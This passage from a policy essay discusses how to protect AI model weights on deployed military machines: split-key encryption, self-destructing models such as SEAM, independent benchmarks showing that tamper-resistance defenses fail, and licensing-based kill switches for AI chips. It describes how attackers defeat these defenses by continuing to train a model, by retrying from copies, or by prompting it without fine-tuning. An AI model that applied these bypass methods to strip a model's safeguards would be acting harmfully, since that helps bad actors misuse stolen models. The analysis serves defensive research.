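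A copy could also fall back to limited duties. Aarne and Petrie discuss an AI chip that would return to a "baseline" set of rules when its permission expires, so that it could still run small computations. They expect this to be very hard to build into early versions. A vehicle might fall back more simply, by wiping its main model and driving home with a small one whose capture would matter little.

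### Keeping part of the key off the machine

The owner can set up the machine so that it never stores the whole key. The machine holds one random 256-bit number and the owner holds another. Comparing the two bit by bit, as in Frankel's one-time pad, produces the key, and neither number alone reveals anything about it. When the machine starts, it requests the owner's number, computes the key and keeps it only in working memory, so switching the machine off erases the key.

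A captor who seizes a switched-off copy gets only encrypted weights and half of the secret needed to decrypt them, so the copy doesn't have to detect the capture or erase anything in storage. If a false alarm makes a running copy delete its key, it can request the other half of the secret again. The owner can disable a missing machine by refusing its next request, which is safer than sending an erase order that may never arrive.

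A running copy still needs tamper sensors to clear the readable weights from its memory, but a false alarm now forces a restart instead of destroying the copy.

The bigger drawback is that a copy can't restart without a link to its owner. If each copy's link works 90% of the time and a software fault forces all 1,000 to restart, about 100 will have to wait. If the links are jammed, all 1,000 will, so an enemy who could both cause the fault and jam the links would stop the whole force for as long as the jamming lasted.

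Nearby copies could hold the missing number instead. The owner could split it into 20 parts and store them on 20 neighboring machines, so that any five parts could rebuild it. A copy could then restart without reaching headquarters, but an enemy who captured it and five of its neighbors could read the weights.

### Models that collapse when a captor retrains them

Another approach makes misuse the trigger. A captor who wants to use a stolen model for a new purpose will often fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Self-Destructing Models* that a model be trained in advance so that fine-tuning it for a harmful task would take much more data or computing power. Ideally, an adversary would do better to train a new model from scratch.

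"Self-Destructing Models" demonstrated the idea on a small language model. After the treatment, the model could still learn to classify people's professions, but it mostly couldn't learn to identify their gender. The method obstructed the unwanted training but, despite its name, didn't destroy the model.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, came closer to real self-destruction with a method called SEAM. Training changes a model's weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces its errors on the training examples. That direction comes from a calculation called the gradient. Let *g*ₐ be the gradient for harmful examples and *g*_b the gradient for harmless ones. SEAM adds a penalty to the model's original training:

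penalty = cos(*g*ₐ, *g*_b)

The cosine is 1 when the two directions are the same and −1 when they are opposite, so reducing the penalty pushes them apart. A captor who later trains the model on harmful examples therefore also makes it perform worse on harmless ones. A second term makes the harmful training take more steps, which gives the damage time to build up.

SEAM reduced performance very little in normal use. A protected Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights averaged 50.8% on four general tests, compared with 51.6% for the original. When Wang and colleagues trained the protected model on 1,000 harmful examples with the most aggressive settings, its average fell below 30%, which is close to guessing on some tests. With gentler settings, it kept most of its ability, but its answers remained largely harmless. The gradient penalty roughly tripled the time needed to prepare the model.

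An enemy can't set off this collapse from a distance, because only someone who can already change the weights can retrain them. An enemy might still cause it by slipping harmful examples into the owner's training data, but that seems difficult. SEAM's general score stayed above 50% when up to a fifth of the data was harmful.

Independent tests of related methods have been discouraging. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models against nine kinds of tampering, searching through 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general ability. Every model had at least one serious weakness. They also tried seven defenses, including SDD, which makes a model degrade itself when someone retrains it for harm. On two of the three models they used, the version defended with SDD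 had an average harmfulness score within 0.04 of the undefended version's after malicious tampering, on a scale from 0 to 1.

SEAM wasn't among the seven, but the search through settings points to a general weakness. A captor can copy the file before training it, so if one attempt makes the model collapse, the captor can start again from the copy with different settings.

Attackers also seem able to overcome defenses by continuing to train the model. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) sorts fifteen defenses into those that block harmful training and those that let it ruin the model. Every defense evaluated weakened as training continued. In the harshest test on one model, six defended versions ended within 0.013 of the undefended version's harmfulness score. Hossain and colleagues warn that a badly damaged model can give answers that count as harmful but are of little practical use, so the score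 can mislead here.

A captor may not need to retrain the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, got harmful answers from SEAM-protected models without fine-tuning them, and so without triggering the collapse.

SEAM is also poorly suited to captured weapons for two other reasons. A captor who wants to learn how the force behaves will run the weights without retraining them. And a captor who does retrain a copy may want it to do the same job for the other side. SEAM pushes apart the gradients for harmful and harmless tasks, but learning to recognize one army's tanks is almost the same task as learning to recognize another's. It is hard to see how a model could stay good at one and collapse when trained on the other. Wang and colleagues also call for further research on very large models and on attackers who take special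 care to preserve the model's abilities.

### The dispute over switching off AI chips

Governments and companies are having a civilian version of this argument over AI chips. Under offline licensing, a chip stops working unless it regularly receives a new license, so whoever signs the licenses can disable a chip by not signing a new one.

Aarne and Petrie describe using chip licensing to address a problem similar to capture. A state that had agreed to limits on AI could hide some chips and claim to have lost them. If the missing chips then received no licenses, other states would have less reason to worry.

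Aarne and Petrie also warn that a state could use licensing to disable its rivals' chips. If it had found a way around the mechanism on its own chips, it could refuse to sign new permissions and shut down everyone else's. Letting some of the approvers extend existing permissions would prevent this, but the right number is hard to choose. If there are three approvers and an extension needs two, any two can make demands of the third. If it needs only one, a state could secretly extend old, looser rules for its own data centers. For licenses, they suggest accepting a signature from any one of several major states, so that chips would stop only if all of those states refused.

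Some states might still want the power to disable a rival's AI chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that it could give lagging states leverage to slow the leaders down or gain a share of the technology, as a less violent variant of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

Dalrymple wants to restrict the power itself. In his version of flexHEG, an authority could limit what a chip computes, but only under policies it had disclosed, with no secret way to shut down the owner's work. A quorum of authorities could update the policies, perhaps every ten minutes, and change its own membership. An update could permanently rule out certain kinds of future policy, letting the authorities make promises they couldn't break. Aarne and Petrie agree that such limits would be useful but consider them technically hard to implement, because somebody has to define precisely what future policies may not do.

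An armed force could use the same principle to permanently rule out a mass erase command. Frankel's disable code would have done the same for a single missile after launch. The owner would have to be very sure of this decision, because it couldn't restore the command if an enemy later overran much of the force.

In an essay published by IFP, a policy research group, a flexHEG co-author calls for a three-year public research program costing about $30 million. The co-author wants the designs developed in the open so that outside experts can look for backdoors.

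Requiring several signatures and public rules partly addresses NVIDIA's 2025 objection that kill switches are single points of control. A flaw in the mechanism would still be dangerous. Aarne and Petrie warn that one vulnerability might let a state quickly compromise a very large number of devices. They also oppose letting one bloc build the processor that governs another's chips, because the builder might use a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism to restrict those chips.

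In the United States, the current dispute is mainly over verifying where chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make companies verify that advanced chips sold abroad haven't been smuggled to places such as China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said privately that the company could verify chips' locations. They put nothing in writing, and the company didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

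Even if Foster is right, his claim doesn't contradict NVIDIA's case against kill switches, because a company may be able to build something and still think it dangerous. Location reporting is also much less risky than a kill switch, because a false report may start an investigation but doesn't stop the chip.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The version quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise, would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. This mechanism could be as simple as periodic inspections. The department would also have to study further safeguards against misuse and theft, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. That study could revive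 discussion of remote disabling, which none of the reported provisions requires.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee approved adding the bill and two others on chip exports to the annual defense package. Congress still had to pass the package, which it has done every year for half a century.

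If offline licensing became standard on AI chips, an armed force that bought them would depend on whoever signed the licenses. The June memorandum guarantees that no vendor can disable a fielded system without federal approval. To keep that guarantee, the US military would have to sign its own licenses or buy chips that didn't need any.

### Leaving self-erasure out

The owner can also build the copies without self-erasure, much as the US military builds its nuclear missiles without self-destruct. A false capture signal then couldn't erase them. Encryption and a strong enclosure would still slow captors down, and troops or aircraft could destroy a lost machine if they could reach it, as they did with the transports in Iran. But an enemy who got past the enclosure would have the weights.

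The risk of capture is easiest to accept when the weights are worth little to the enemy. The owner could keep its best model at home and deploy a smaller one trained for a single job, or start from a model that anyone can download. Either choice gives up some ability or secrecy before the fighting starts, but the owner loses less if a copy is captured.

The owner could also replace the model after a capture. Sending 200 gigabytes of new weights over a 10-megabit-per-second link would take about 44 hours for each copy. If retraining changed only 1% of the weights, the update could take less than half an hour. In the earlier model, if replacement halved the loss from a capture, the spoofing risk at which self-erasure stops being worthwhile would also halve, from 3.6% to 1.8%. An owner who can replace its model quickly therefore has less reason to install a trigger.

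Replacement is possible only if the owner knows that a copy is missing and has a working link and a secure way to install updates. Even then, a new model trained on mostly the same data may make many of the same mistakes, so the captor could still learn a good deal about the new force from the old copy.
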